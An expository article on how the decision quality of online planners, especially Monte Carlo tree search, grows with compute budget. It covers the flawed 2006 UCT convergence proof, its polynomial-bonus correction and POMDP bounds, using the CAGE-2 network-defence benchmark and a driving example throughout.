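# Anytime Search Budgets in Planning: How Decision Quality Grows with Compute Time, and What Convergence Guarantees Promise

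## Online planners and how their budgets are counted

An online planner is a program that chooses each action only when it is due. It uses a model of the world to simulate possible futures, then picks the action whose futures turn out best on average. A chess program with ten seconds left on its clock works this way, and so does an experimental program that guards a computer network and has a few seconds to respond to each alarm. The planner's search budget is the compute it may use for one decision. More search usually improves the choice, though not at a steady rate.

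A driver crossing a city to catch a train illustrates the basic terms. The state is everything that affects what happens next, here the junction the car has reached and the traffic on each road. An action is a turn. A reward is a number that scores each step, here minus one for every minute on the road, so the best total is the closest to zero. The horizon is the number of junctions ahead that the driver considers. A policy is a rule that gives a turn for every state, such as "take the ring road after four o'clock". A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly sampled next state and its reward. One simulation is one possible trip, produced by running the simulator from junction to junction.

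If the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and not on how the car got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP assumes that the driver sees the whole state. Real drivers don't know whether the bridge around the next bend has a jam; they have brake lights and the radio. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds such observations to the model, along with the probability of each one in each state. The driver then has to act on a belief, which is a probability for every state the city might be in. Bayes' rule keeps the belief up to date. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, give the update in a form equivalent to

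$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the model, and the factor in front weights each state by how likely it makes the new observation $o_t$. Suppose the driver gives a jam on the bridge a 30% chance, and brake lights appear 80% of the time when there is a jam and 20% of the time when there isn't. After seeing brake lights, the driver should raise the chance to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The compute needed for an exact update grows with the square of the number of states, and Le and Stadler put the number of states in their network-defence problem at around $10^{39}$. Planners therefore replace the full belief with a sample of states, called particles. In the driver's case, these could be a thousand possible versions of the city, about 630 of them with a jam.

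Offline training uses compute before deployment to produce a policy, typically a neural network, that then answers almost instantly. An online planner uses compute at the moment of decision. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) compares the two approaches on CAGE-2, a public benchmark in which a program defends a small simulated network. The trained defender took 2,000 minutes to train and then about $10^{-4}$ seconds per decision. The planners did no training and searched for between 0.05 and 30 seconds per decision. Training happens once, while search is repeated for every decision. At 15 seconds each, 8,000 decisions would use the same 2,000 minutes of compute as the training, so a defender that makes millions of decisions would use less compute in total if it were trained. But timing matters too, because the planner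 searches while the intruder is already moving. The two approaches are also commonly combined, with the planner using a trained network to estimate the rewards beyond the point where its search stops.

### Anytime algorithms, contracts and profiles

The theory of such budgets goes back to Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt, objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the robot is more likely to classify an object correctly the longer it studies the image. A program that needs exactly two seconds fails if it has only one and wastes three if it has five. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that a scheduler can suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that return an answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve with time in a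 well-behaved way. They called these anytime algorithms.

A contract algorithm, by contrast, must know its time limit before it starts. It uses the limit to set its own parameters, for instance how many steps ahead to look, and it may have nothing to show if someone stops it early. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, point out that contract algorithms are often easier to design, and that anyone can turn one into an interruptible procedure by running it again and again with longer limits. (They use "anytime" for both sorts; Dean and Boddy's conditions fit only the interruptible sort, and that narrower sense is the common one.) The schedule they take as their starting point comes from Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*: contracts of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The worst moment to stop is just before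 a contract finishes. At time 15, with the contract of length 8 about to end, the best finished answer comes from the contract of length 4, so the procedure has used 3.75 times the compute that its answer needed. The ratio climbs towards 4 as the contracts grow and never passes it. A later proof by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing showed that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee less than 4. With $m$ processors, Bernstein and colleagues proved, the best achievable ratio is

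$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m},$$

which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and approaches 1 as processors multiply.

Monte Carlo tree search, the family of planners that Hammar and colleagues use, needs no such conversion. It updates its averages after every simulation, so it can stop after any of them and return the action that looks best so far.

An algorithm's performance profile is the curve of its answer quality against compute time. Dean and Boddy sorted profiles by shape. Some procedures return nothing until a fixed time, then a full answer. Others improve linearly, with or without a ceiling. The most useful class has diminishing returns, meaning that quality keeps rising but the slope never increases. Here is a profile of that class for the driver, with invented numbers, in a city where the best route takes 28 minutes on average.

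| Compute per decision | Average trip (minutes) | Minutes saved per added second of compute |
|---|---|---|
| none (drive straight on) | 42 | |
| 0.1 s | 36 | 60 |
| 1 s | 31 | 5.6 |
| 10 s | 28.5 | 0.28 |
| 100 s | 28.1 | 0.004 |

Each row after the second has ten times the compute of the row above it, and the last tenfold increase shortens the drive by 24 seconds. If the car has to wait at the kerb while the planner runs, that increase makes the whole trip more than a minute longer.

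A profile describes an algorithm's average performance on a class of problems. As Bernstein and colleagues note, nobody knows the profile for a single problem in advance. A single run of a planner that relies on random sampling can also get worse for a while if a few lucky simulations make a bad action look good. The usual remedy is to average over many problems. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2007) did this for a path-finding algorithm, averaging over every instance of the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game. It drew a separate curve for each of three settings of one parameter, since the settings matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when one system contains several anytime algorithms.

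### Seconds, simulations and nodes

Researchers state search budgets in seconds, simulations or nodes, and converting between these units requires extra information. Deadlines are set in seconds, but the work done in a second depends on the processor, the programming language and the simulator. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the machine, so it is better for comparing algorithms, although a simulation that looks fifty steps ahead takes far more compute than one that looks four. Nodes are the entries in the search tree, and their number measures memory as well as effort. One simulation may add a single node, or one for every action available at the point where it leaves the tree. The planner of Hammar and colleagues does the latter, so in a problem with 145 actions a single simulation could add 145 nodes.

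For a planner that runs one simulation after another and spends most of its time inside the simulator, the conversion is

$$\text{simulations} \approx \frac{\text{seconds} \times \text{simulator steps per second}}{\text{steps per simulation}}.$$

Suppose a network simulator computes 1,000 steps a second and each simulation runs for 10 steps. A planner can then run 500 simulations in five seconds. CAGE-2 gives the defender 145 possible actions at each step, so if the planner spread its simulations evenly, each action would get three or four, which is hardly enough to tell a good action from one that scored well by chance.

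With a faster simulator, the same planner can run more simulations in a fixed time. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, rewrote the CAGE-2 simulator as a lightweight version called MiniCAGE and measured speed-ups of roughly 15, 65, 950 and 800 times across four run sizes. At the 15-fold speed-up, the same five seconds allow 7,500 simulations, or about 50 per action. At 950-fold, they allow 475,000, or more than 3,000 per action. But the 950-fold speed-up comes from running 100 copies of the network in parallel on one CPU. Tree search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, so it cannot launch a hundred at once and keep the same behaviour. For a planner that runs one simulation at a time, the 15-fold speed-up is probably the safer guide.

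To check that the faster simulator models the same network, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions, with 500 episodes of 100 steps for each pairing. The total rewards correlated at 1.00. They also shortened the list of actions by replacing the separate types of decoy with one decoy action per machine. Even without the faster simulator, this would make a search budget go further, since the same number of simulations would be divided among fewer actions.

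In the algorithm of Hammar and colleagues, as written, the search time covers only the tree search, not the refresh of a 1,000-particle belief that comes before it. Refreshing a particle takes at least one simulated step, so at the illustrative 1,000 steps a second, the refresh would add at least a second to every decision, far more than their smallest search budget of 0.05 seconds. Their times are for Python code running on an M2 Ultra processor.

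### Yardsticks for a decision

The plainest measure of a planner is the total reward it collects in an episode,

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t,$$

averaged over many episodes. Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A planner may search with one value of $\gamma$ while the benchmark scores it with another. Hammar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in their planner, so a penalty at step 100 counts for about 37% of its face value when the planner looks ahead from the first step. Le and Stadler define the defender's goal with $\gamma = 1$.

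Regret measures the distance from the best possible choice. Write $\mu^*$ for the expected reward of the best action and $\mu_a$ for that of action $a$. After $n$ simulations in which the planner tried actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and then settled on $\hat a$,

$$\text{cumulative regret} = n\mu^* - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_{a_i}, \qquad \text{simple regret} = \mu^* - \mu_{\hat a}.$$

Suppose the driver has three routes with average times of 28, 31 and 36 minutes, and the planner spends 70, 20 and 10 simulations on them. Its cumulative regret is 20 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 140 minutes, but the driver loses none of this time because the trips are simulated. If the planner then picks the 28-minute route, its simple regret is zero. If it picks the 31-minute route, its simple regret is 3 minutes, which the driver does lose. For a planner that acts only after it has finished simulating, simple regret is what matters.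 Yet UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, takes its rule for choosing simulations from a method designed to keep cumulative regret low.

Hammar and colleagues report a different kind of cumulative regret. For each minute of compute, they take the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward of the method's current strategy, then add up these gaps. A method that needs hours of training before it performs well therefore accumulates regret throughout those hours. Because computing the true optimum is infeasible, they use the best reward known so far instead. If a better strategy exists, their figures understate every method's regret by the same amount.

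In games the usual yardstick is Elo, a rating scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, the scale predicts that A will score

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. Without draws, $E_A$ is A's chance of winning. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Researchers can give one copy of a program twice the thinking time of another, let the two play a long match, and express the value of the extra time as a rating gap.

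### The rules of CAGE-2

CAGE-2 began as a public competition, and *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out its rules. The network supports a factory and has three segments. The first holds user machines, the second holds servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational machines and the operational server, which the factory needs to run. The intruder starts with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. To spread, the intruder has to discover the machines in a segment, scan one for weaknesses, exploit a weakness, and raise its access to root. Once it has root on the operational server, it can disrupt the service that server provides.

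The intruder follows a script. Under the B-line script, it knows the layout and heads for the operational server by the shortest route. Under Meander, it doesn't know the layout and tries to take every machine in a segment before moving on to the next. Under Sleep, it does nothing, which tests whether a defender can tell when there is no threat. Because no script involves planning against the defender, a planner can treat the intruder as part of the environment, much as the driver treats traffic, so a POMDP suffices as a model.

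On each turn the defender chooses one action. It can analyse a machine for signs of intrusion, plant one of eight kinds of decoy service on it, remove the intruder's foothold, or restore the machine to a clean state. Removal fails if the intruder already has root access. Restoring works even then, but it carries a penalty and deletes the machine's decoys. Counting each kind of decoy separately, there are eleven actions for each of 13 machines. The defender can also monitor the whole network or do nothing, which brings the total to 145. Alerts are unreliable, so the defender never knows for certain which machines the intruder holds.

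Every term in the score is a penalty. At each step the defender receives

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,i,$$

where $h$ is the number of user and operational machines on which the intruder has root, $s$ is the number of servers on which it has root, $r$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and $i$ is 1 if the intruder disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" forgives the foothold that the defender cannot remove. A step in which the intruder has root on two further user machines and one server while the defender restores something costs 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. A perfect episode scores zero. Kiely and colleagues ran each entry for 1,000 episodes against each intruder at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Penalties accumulate, so scores are comparable only for the same intruder and the same length. For a sense of scale, the leading entries lost about 3.5 points in 30 steps against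 B-line and between 11 and 14 in 100. A gap of one point is therefore worth one restore, or one step with an intruder in control of a server.

Published versions of these rules differ in small ways. Kiely and colleagues penalize a compromised machine only once the intruder has root on it, as do Hammar and colleagues. The model of Le and Stadler penalizes any compromised machine, so a planner using their penalties is penalized earlier in an attack. Emerson and colleagues found that, in the original simulator, only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty, some intrusions never reached the defender's observations, and one kind of decoy was misidentified as another. Hammar and colleagues name the exact version of the simulator they ran, and a score without that detail is harder to compare with theirs.

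## How tree search turns simulations into decisions, and the proof that it converges

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the results of its simulations in a tree. The root is the present state, each branch is an action, and the node at the end of a branch is the state that follows. For every action at every node, the planner records how many simulations took it and their average total reward from that point on. Each new simulation updates these numbers along a single path in four steps, which *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backup.

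In the driver example, the planner has to choose between the ring road and the bridge at a junction. In the selection step, it starts at the root and moves down the tree, using a formula to pick an action at each node from the stored counts and averages. When it reaches a junction that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node for that junction in the expansion step. In the simulation step, it finishes the trip from there with a fast default policy, such as turning at random. In the backup step, it adds one to the count of every action on the path and updates each action's average with the trip's total. It repeats these steps from the root until time runs out, then takes the action at the root with the highest average.

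AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, replaces the random turns with a trained neural network that estimates the rewards beyond the new node. Random play and the network are both leaf evaluators, and the quality of the evaluator limits what extra simulations can achieve.

The selection step saves work by giving fewer samples to actions that have done badly so far. Sparse sampling, an earlier method by Kearns and colleagues, gives every action at every node the same number of samples. If a planner could rule out half of the actions at each level of a tree ten levels deep, it would need only about a thousandth of the work.

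### Two formulas for selection

In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed UCT, which gives each action the score

$$\bar X_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

and selects the action with the highest one. Here $\bar X_a$ is the action's average result, $n_a$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $N$ is the number that have passed through the node, and $c$ is a constant. The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as the planner tries the action and grows slowly while the planner tries others.

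Suppose each trip earns a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for earlier arrival. The ring road has averaged 0.6 over 8 simulations and the bridge 0.5 over 2, so $N = 10$ and $\ln N \approx 2.30$. With $c = 1$, the ring road scores $0.6 + \sqrt{2.30/8} = 1.14$ and the bridge scores $0.5 + \sqrt{2.30/2} = 1.57$, so the planner simulates the bridge despite its lower average. If the bridge keeps averaging 0.5, it gets four simulations in a row before the ring road's score overtakes it. With $c$ below about 0.19, the planner would have simulated the ring road instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kocsis and Szepesvári start from a constant of $\sqrt 2$, and they multiply the bonus by the horizon when rewards add up over many steps.

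AlphaZero uses a different formula. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, set it beside UCT and write it in a form equivalent to

$$Q_a + c_{\text{puct}}\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n_a + 1},$$

where $Q_a$ is again the average result, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a small constant such as 2 or 4, and $P_a$ is the weight that the trained network gives the action before any search. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$ and equal weights of 0.5, the ring road scores 0.95 and the bridge 1.55, so the planner again tries the bridge. If the network gives the ring road a weight of 0.9 and the bridge 0.1, the scores become 1.23 and 0.71, and the planner stays on the ring road. Training therefore affects the search twice, through the estimates at the leaves and through the order in which the planner tries actions.

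### The 2006 claim

UCT's formula comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and chooses one to play at each turn. Suppose a machine's payoffs are independent draws between 0 and 1. After $t$ turns in all and $s$ on this machine, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of its average payoff lying more than $\sqrt{2 \ln t / s}$ above its true mean is at most $t^{-4}$. After 100 turns, that is one in a hundred million. The logarithm in the bonus comes from this inequality. The bandit rule UCB1 uses the same bonus, and its expected total loss compared with always playing the best machine grows only as fast as $\ln t$.

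At each node of a search tree, the planner faces a bandit problem in which each action is a machine, but the payoffs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Early simulations over the bridge take poor turns on the far side because the planner has little data on the junctions there. Later simulations take better turns, so the bridge's average payoff rises until the choices beyond it settle.

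Kocsis and Szepesvári handled the drift by requiring a node's payoffs to meet two conditions. The expected average payoff of each action must approach a limit, and the actual average must stay near its expectation, with an exponentially small chance of a large error. Their proof uses induction on the tree's depth. In a tree one level deep, payoffs are independent draws and both conditions hold. The proof then assumes that they hold for every tree of depth $D - 1$ and considers a root whose actions each lead to such a tree. The number of simulations spent on an inferior action grows only as $\ln n$. The root's average includes those simulations, so it differs from the best action's value by an amount of order $\ln n / n$, plus any drift the best action still has. If the root's average also stays close enough to its expectation, the root satisfies both conditions, which extends the result to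 trees of depth $D$.

The resulting theorem covers MDPs with a finite horizon. After $n$ simulations, the expected error of the root's average is $O(\log n / n)$, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as a power of $n$. Later work builds on this 2006 argument, including the convergence proof that Hammar and colleagues give for their network defender.

### Where the proof breaks

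The weak step is the claim that a node's average inherits the exponentially small chance of a large error. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced this claim to a lemma in a longer 2006 report containing the detailed proofs. The lemma requires a sequence of random quantities to be conditionally independent, meaning that none of them gives information about the others once the shared history is known. They are not conditionally independent in a tree search, because each choice depends on earlier results in the branches below. Shah and colleagues therefore call the proof of the main theorem incorrect as stated. Their 2019 version cites Szepesvári himself for the proof's incompleteness.

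They also doubt that a better lemma could repair the step, because exponential concentration fails even for an ordinary bandit without drift. Audibert and colleagues showed in 2009 that the regret of the UCB rule concentrates only polynomially. Salomon and Audibert showed in 2011 that no strategy can do better in general unless it knows the number of turns in advance.

An example with two roads shows why. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the ring road always scores 0.5, while the bridge scores 1 on 60% of trips and 0 on the rest, so the bridge is better on average. If the bridge fails on its first $s$ simulations, its average is zero and its selection score is $0.5\sqrt{\ln N / s}$, which does not reach 0.5 until $N$ is about $e^s$. Ten failures in a row have a chance of about one in 9,500, and after them the planner does not try the bridge again until about simulation 22,000. Twenty failures have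 a chance of one in 91 million and delay the next try until about simulation 490 million. The chance that the delay lasts $n$ simulations falls roughly as $n^{-0.92}$. With the original constant of $\sqrt 2$, it falls much faster, at about $n^{-7.3}$, but that is still a power of $n$. Exponential concentration would need it to fall as $e^{-kn}$ for some constant $k$.

The error matters at the parent node, where the logarithmic bonus is just wide enough to cover the average's errors if large ones are exponentially rare. If they are more common, the search can dismiss a good branch there more often than the proof allows.

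### A bonus that grows faster

Shah and colleagues replaced the exponential condition with a weaker one that does survive the climb. It requires constants $\beta > 1$, $\xi > 0$ and $\tfrac12 \le \eta < 1$ such that, for every $z \ge 1$ and every number of tries $s$,

$$\Pr\!\left(\left|\bar X_s - \mu\right| \ge s^{\eta - 1} z\right) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}},$$

where $\bar X_s$ is the average after $s$ tries and $\mu$ is its limit. The form of the bonus follows from this inequality. To keep the chance of error at step $t$ below $t^{-\alpha}$, set $\beta / z^\xi = t^{-\alpha}$ and solve for $z$, which gives $z = \beta^{1/\xi} t^{\alpha/\xi}$. The average can then be off by as much as

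$$B_{t,s} = \frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\, t^{\alpha/\xi}}{s^{1-\eta}}.$$

Applying the same recipe to Hoeffding's inequality gives the logarithmic bonus. With $\eta = \tfrac12$ and $\alpha = \xi/4$, the new bonus scales as $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$. Shah and colleagues proved that if every action at a node satisfies the polynomial condition and the planner uses this bonus, the node's own average also satisfies the condition, with a smaller exponent $\xi$, which restores the induction.

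For an action that the planner has tried 100 times, the three bonuses compare as follows, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Simulations through the node | UCT: $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ | Corrected UCT: $N^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ | AlphaZero: $\sqrt N/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 9.9 |

Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, already used a polynomial bonus, of the form $t^{1/2}/s$, where $s$ is the action's count. But their theorem does not cover AlphaZero's rule, because the theorem's bonus shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{s}$, while AlphaZero's shrinks as $1/s$.

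Because of the faster growth, the corrected rule simulates inferior actions more often. At a node with a million simulations, UCT gives about 1,300 of them to an action whose true value is 0.1 below the best one. The corrected rule gives that action about 57,000, and this number grows as the square root of $N$. These simulations lower the node's average, so its error shrinks as $\sqrt n / n = n^{-1/2}$, rather than as $\log n / n$, the rate in the 2006 theorem.

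The corrected theorem states that after $n$ simulations the estimate $\hat V_n(s)$ of the value of the root state $s$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)] - V^*(s)\,\right| \;\le\; \delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}), \qquad \delta = \gamma^H .$$

$V^*(s)$ is the true value under the best policy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error that the leaf evaluator makes on any state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H$ is the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink only the second term, and halving it takes four times as many. Suppose the evaluator is off by up to 5 points and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The first term is then 4.5 points with a tree 10 levels deep and 1.8 points with one 100 levels deep. Reducing it further requires a deeper tree or a better evaluator.

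Because $\delta$ is below 1, a search with enough simulations returns a better estimate than the evaluator it started from. A program can then train a new evaluator on the search results, use it in the next round of search, and repeat, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Shah and colleagues analysed a simple version in which the new evaluator averages the search results of nearby states. They showed that if each state is described by $d$ numbers, reaching an overall error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors. When $d = 2$, halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many samples. No method can do better than $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ on every such problem.

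The theorem bounds the error of the root average, but a planner has to choose an action. With an accurate evaluator, the simulations that begin with a given action cannot on average collect more than that action's true value. So if the root average is near the best possible value, most simulations began with a good action. If the planner picks its action at random, in proportion to the visit counts, its expected simple regret is at most the gap between the expected root average and the best value.

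The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and a simulator that the planner can query at any state and action. It also assumes deterministic transitions, so only the rewards are random. At every node, one action must be strictly better than all others, and the hidden constant grows as its lead over the second-best action shrinks. The tree must have a fixed depth, and every simulation must run to the bottom of it, whereas programs used in practice usually grow their trees one node at a time. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* that much recent theory fixes the tree in advance in this way because a growing tree is hard to analyse.

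The constants also make the theorem hard to use in practice. The exponent $\xi$ shrinks at each level up the tree, so it has to start very large at the bottom. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, $\xi$ must be a little more than four times as large at each level as at the level above, so a tree ten levels deep needs an exponent above 2.4 million at its lowest level. Independent bounded payoffs satisfy the condition for any exponent, but $\beta$ grows with the exponent. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a rough calculation from Hoeffding's inequality puts the factor $\beta^{1/\xi}$ at about 470. A bonus that large would outweigh the differences between actions, and the planner would spread its simulations almost evenly at that level for any realistic budget. A program that uses the $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ form with a small constant may search well, but the theorem doesn't apply to it at that depth.

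### Whether the logarithmic rule converges

The gap in the proof leaves the claim open, but a simpler argument supports its most basic part. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, had already noted that UCT's score is not a true upper confidence bound, because the payoffs at a node are not identically distributed. They added in one sentence that the growing logarithmic term in the score still makes the planner visit every node infinitely often, which guarantees a regret of order $\log n$ in the long run.

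They gave no full proof, but one is easy to complete for a tree of fixed depth with finitely many actions and bounded rewards. If the planner stopped trying an action, that action's count would stay fixed while $\ln N$ kept growing, so its score would eventually exceed every other action's. The planner therefore tries every action infinitely often at every level of the tree, and at the lowest level each average converges to its true mean by the law of large numbers. At the node above, the best action's average eventually exceeds an inferior action's by at least half of the true gap $\Delta$ between them. From then on, the planner can choose the inferior action only while its bonus exceeds $\Delta/2$, which keeps its count below about $4c^2 \ln N / \Delta^2$, a share of $N$ that shrinks to zero. The node's average therefore converges to the best action's value, and the same reasoning applies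 to each node above it, up to the root.

This argument doesn't need exponential concentration, but it sets no limit on how long the averages take to settle. Orseau and Munos describe trees on which UCT would take far longer than any computer could run. The original rule still converges in the limit on such trees, but the finite-time rates that Kocsis and Szepesvári gave for it remain unproved. No later paper appears to contain a complete proof for the original rule. The closest may be *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017), which proves convergence with probability one for a variant of MCTS, also by induction up the tree. It discusses the step needed here, that a node's average converges to the optimal value if visits concentrate on the best action.

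The literature often blurs the difference between a limit and a rate. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) cites Shah and colleagues as having established that logarithmic bonuses "are not sufficient to prove convergence". Shah and colleagues showed only that one proof fails and that its key step probably cannot be repaired. The opposite error appears in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026), which lists the 2006 work among those that provide convergence and concentration results, without mentioning the gap.

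Kocsis and Szepesvári tested the planner on random two-player game trees, some with 2 moves per position and 20 levels, others with 8 moves and 8 levels, and averaged over 200 trees with 200 runs on each. The rate of wrong moves fell to zero after about as many simulations as alpha-beta search, the classical exact method, needs leaf evaluations. These results are encouraging, but the experiments don't test the theorem's exact rule because they used a modified bonus that shrinks with depth.

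### Random transitions and other ways to average

In the driver's city, the same turn leads to a clear junction in some simulations and a traffic jam in others. An action's average therefore mixes results from several nodes in proportions that depend on chance, and a run of clear roads can make a bad turn look good. A proof has to show that this mixture still satisfies the polynomial condition. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the journal version by Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), extends the theorem to this case in an appendix and describes the changes as minor. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) addresses the same problem for the bandit rule at each node.

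*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* also allows random transitions, and it changes the backup step. The ordinary backup gives a node the plain average of its simulations, which is too low as long as some of them explore bad actions. Taking the highest average among the actions would remove that bias, but it would tend to pick out whichever action had been lucky. The power mean lies between the two:

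$$\hat V = \left(\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\hat Q_a^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $\hat Q_a$ is the estimated value of action $a$. For the ring road at 0.6 over 8 simulations and the bridge at 0.5 over 2, $p = 1$ gives the plain average of 0.58. Setting $p = 2$ gives 0.581 and $p = 10$ gives 0.589, and as $p$ grows the result approaches 0.6. The convergence theorem covers every $p \ge 1$, provided that the exponents in a polynomial bonus satisfy certain inequalities at each level of the tree. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) carries the theorem over to robust planning, in which the planner guards against errors in its own model.

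Santos and colleagues changed what the planner optimizes. A driver with a train to catch may prefer a route that always takes 35 minutes to one that takes 28 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, even though the second averages 31.2. The entropic risk measure captures this preference by replacing the mean of a cost $x$ with $\frac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta x}]$, where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in the bonus. At $\beta = 0.1$ per minute, the risky route counts as 40 minutes. Santos and colleagues proved convergence at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but with an extra factor of $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ bounds the costs. With costs of at most 1, that factor is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 400 at $\beta = 3$.

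A planner cannot try every action when actions vary continuously, as when the driver may leave at any moment within the next hour. One family of methods repeatedly splits the hour into smaller intervals and concentrates its simulations on those that look promising. Its bonus has an extra term for how much results can vary within an interval. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) combines this scheme with power-mean backups and a polynomial bonus. Earlier work had established convergence for deterministic transitions, and Dam extended it to random ones. After $n$ simulations, the error falls as $n^{-\zeta}$ for some $\zeta$ below one half. If $\zeta$ were a quarter, halving the error would take sixteen times as many simulations. The theorem assumes that results vary smoothly near the best action, and it applies to a modified algorithm in which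 every simulation runs to a fixed depth.

Rates of $n^{-1/2}$ are slow by the standards of bandit theory. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) compares the corrected UCT with plain UCB1 that treats each complete policy as one slot machine. Each machine's payoffs are then independent draws with no drift, and UCB1's error falls as $\ln n / n$. This advantage is only asymptotic, because the number of policies is usually enormous. Even on empty roads, a driver who faces 10 junctions with 3 turns each has 59,049 routes, and UCB1 has to try each one once before its formula has any effect.

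### A finite-time bound under partial observation

When the planner cannot see the state, its tree branches on actions and observations, so each node stands for a history such as "took the bridge road, saw brake lights". Silver and Veness published the standard algorithm, POMCP, in 2010. In each simulation, POMCP draws one particle from the current belief and selects actions by the UCT rule, and the simulator produces the next state and an observation after each action. Silver and Veness argued that POMCP converges as the number of simulations grows without limit, but they gave no bound for any finite number.

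Kong and Indelman supplied a finite-time bound for a modified version, Corrected-POMCP. It is POMCP with the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues in place of the logarithm, and the rest of the algorithm stays largely the same. After $n$ simulations, the root estimate $\hat V_n$ of the belief's value $V^*$ satisfies

$$\Pr\!\left(\hat V_n - V^* \ge n^{\eta-1} z\right) \le \beta z^{-\xi}$$

for every $z \ge 1$, and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)^{\xi}$. The proof follows the earlier one for MDPs with random transitions, with random observations in the role of random next states.

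The theorem requires bounded rewards and finitely many possible observations, and any observation that can occur must have a probability of at least some fixed $\varphi > 0$. The bound's $\beta$ depends on $\varphi$, which can be very small. For example, ten independent sensors that each raise an alarm one time in ten produce only 1,024 distinct observations, but all ten go off together with a probability of $10^{-10}$. The bound also measures the distance to the best value for the planner's particles, so it does not account for error that arises when the particles misrepresent the true belief.

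Kong and Indelman proposed Voro-POMCPOW for observations that vary continuously, such as the brightness of brake lights. It assigns each observation to the cell with the nearest centre, so that each action has a finite number of branches. The bound adds the error from this grouping to the error from search. In their experiments, both new planners performed competitively with existing ones.

None of these theorems lets a planner compute its remaining error while it runs. The constant $\beta$ in Kong and Indelman's bound depends on $\Delta_{\min}$, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. The planner doesn't know this difference until it has nearly solved the problem.

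## How long convergence can take, and which planners can report their remaining error

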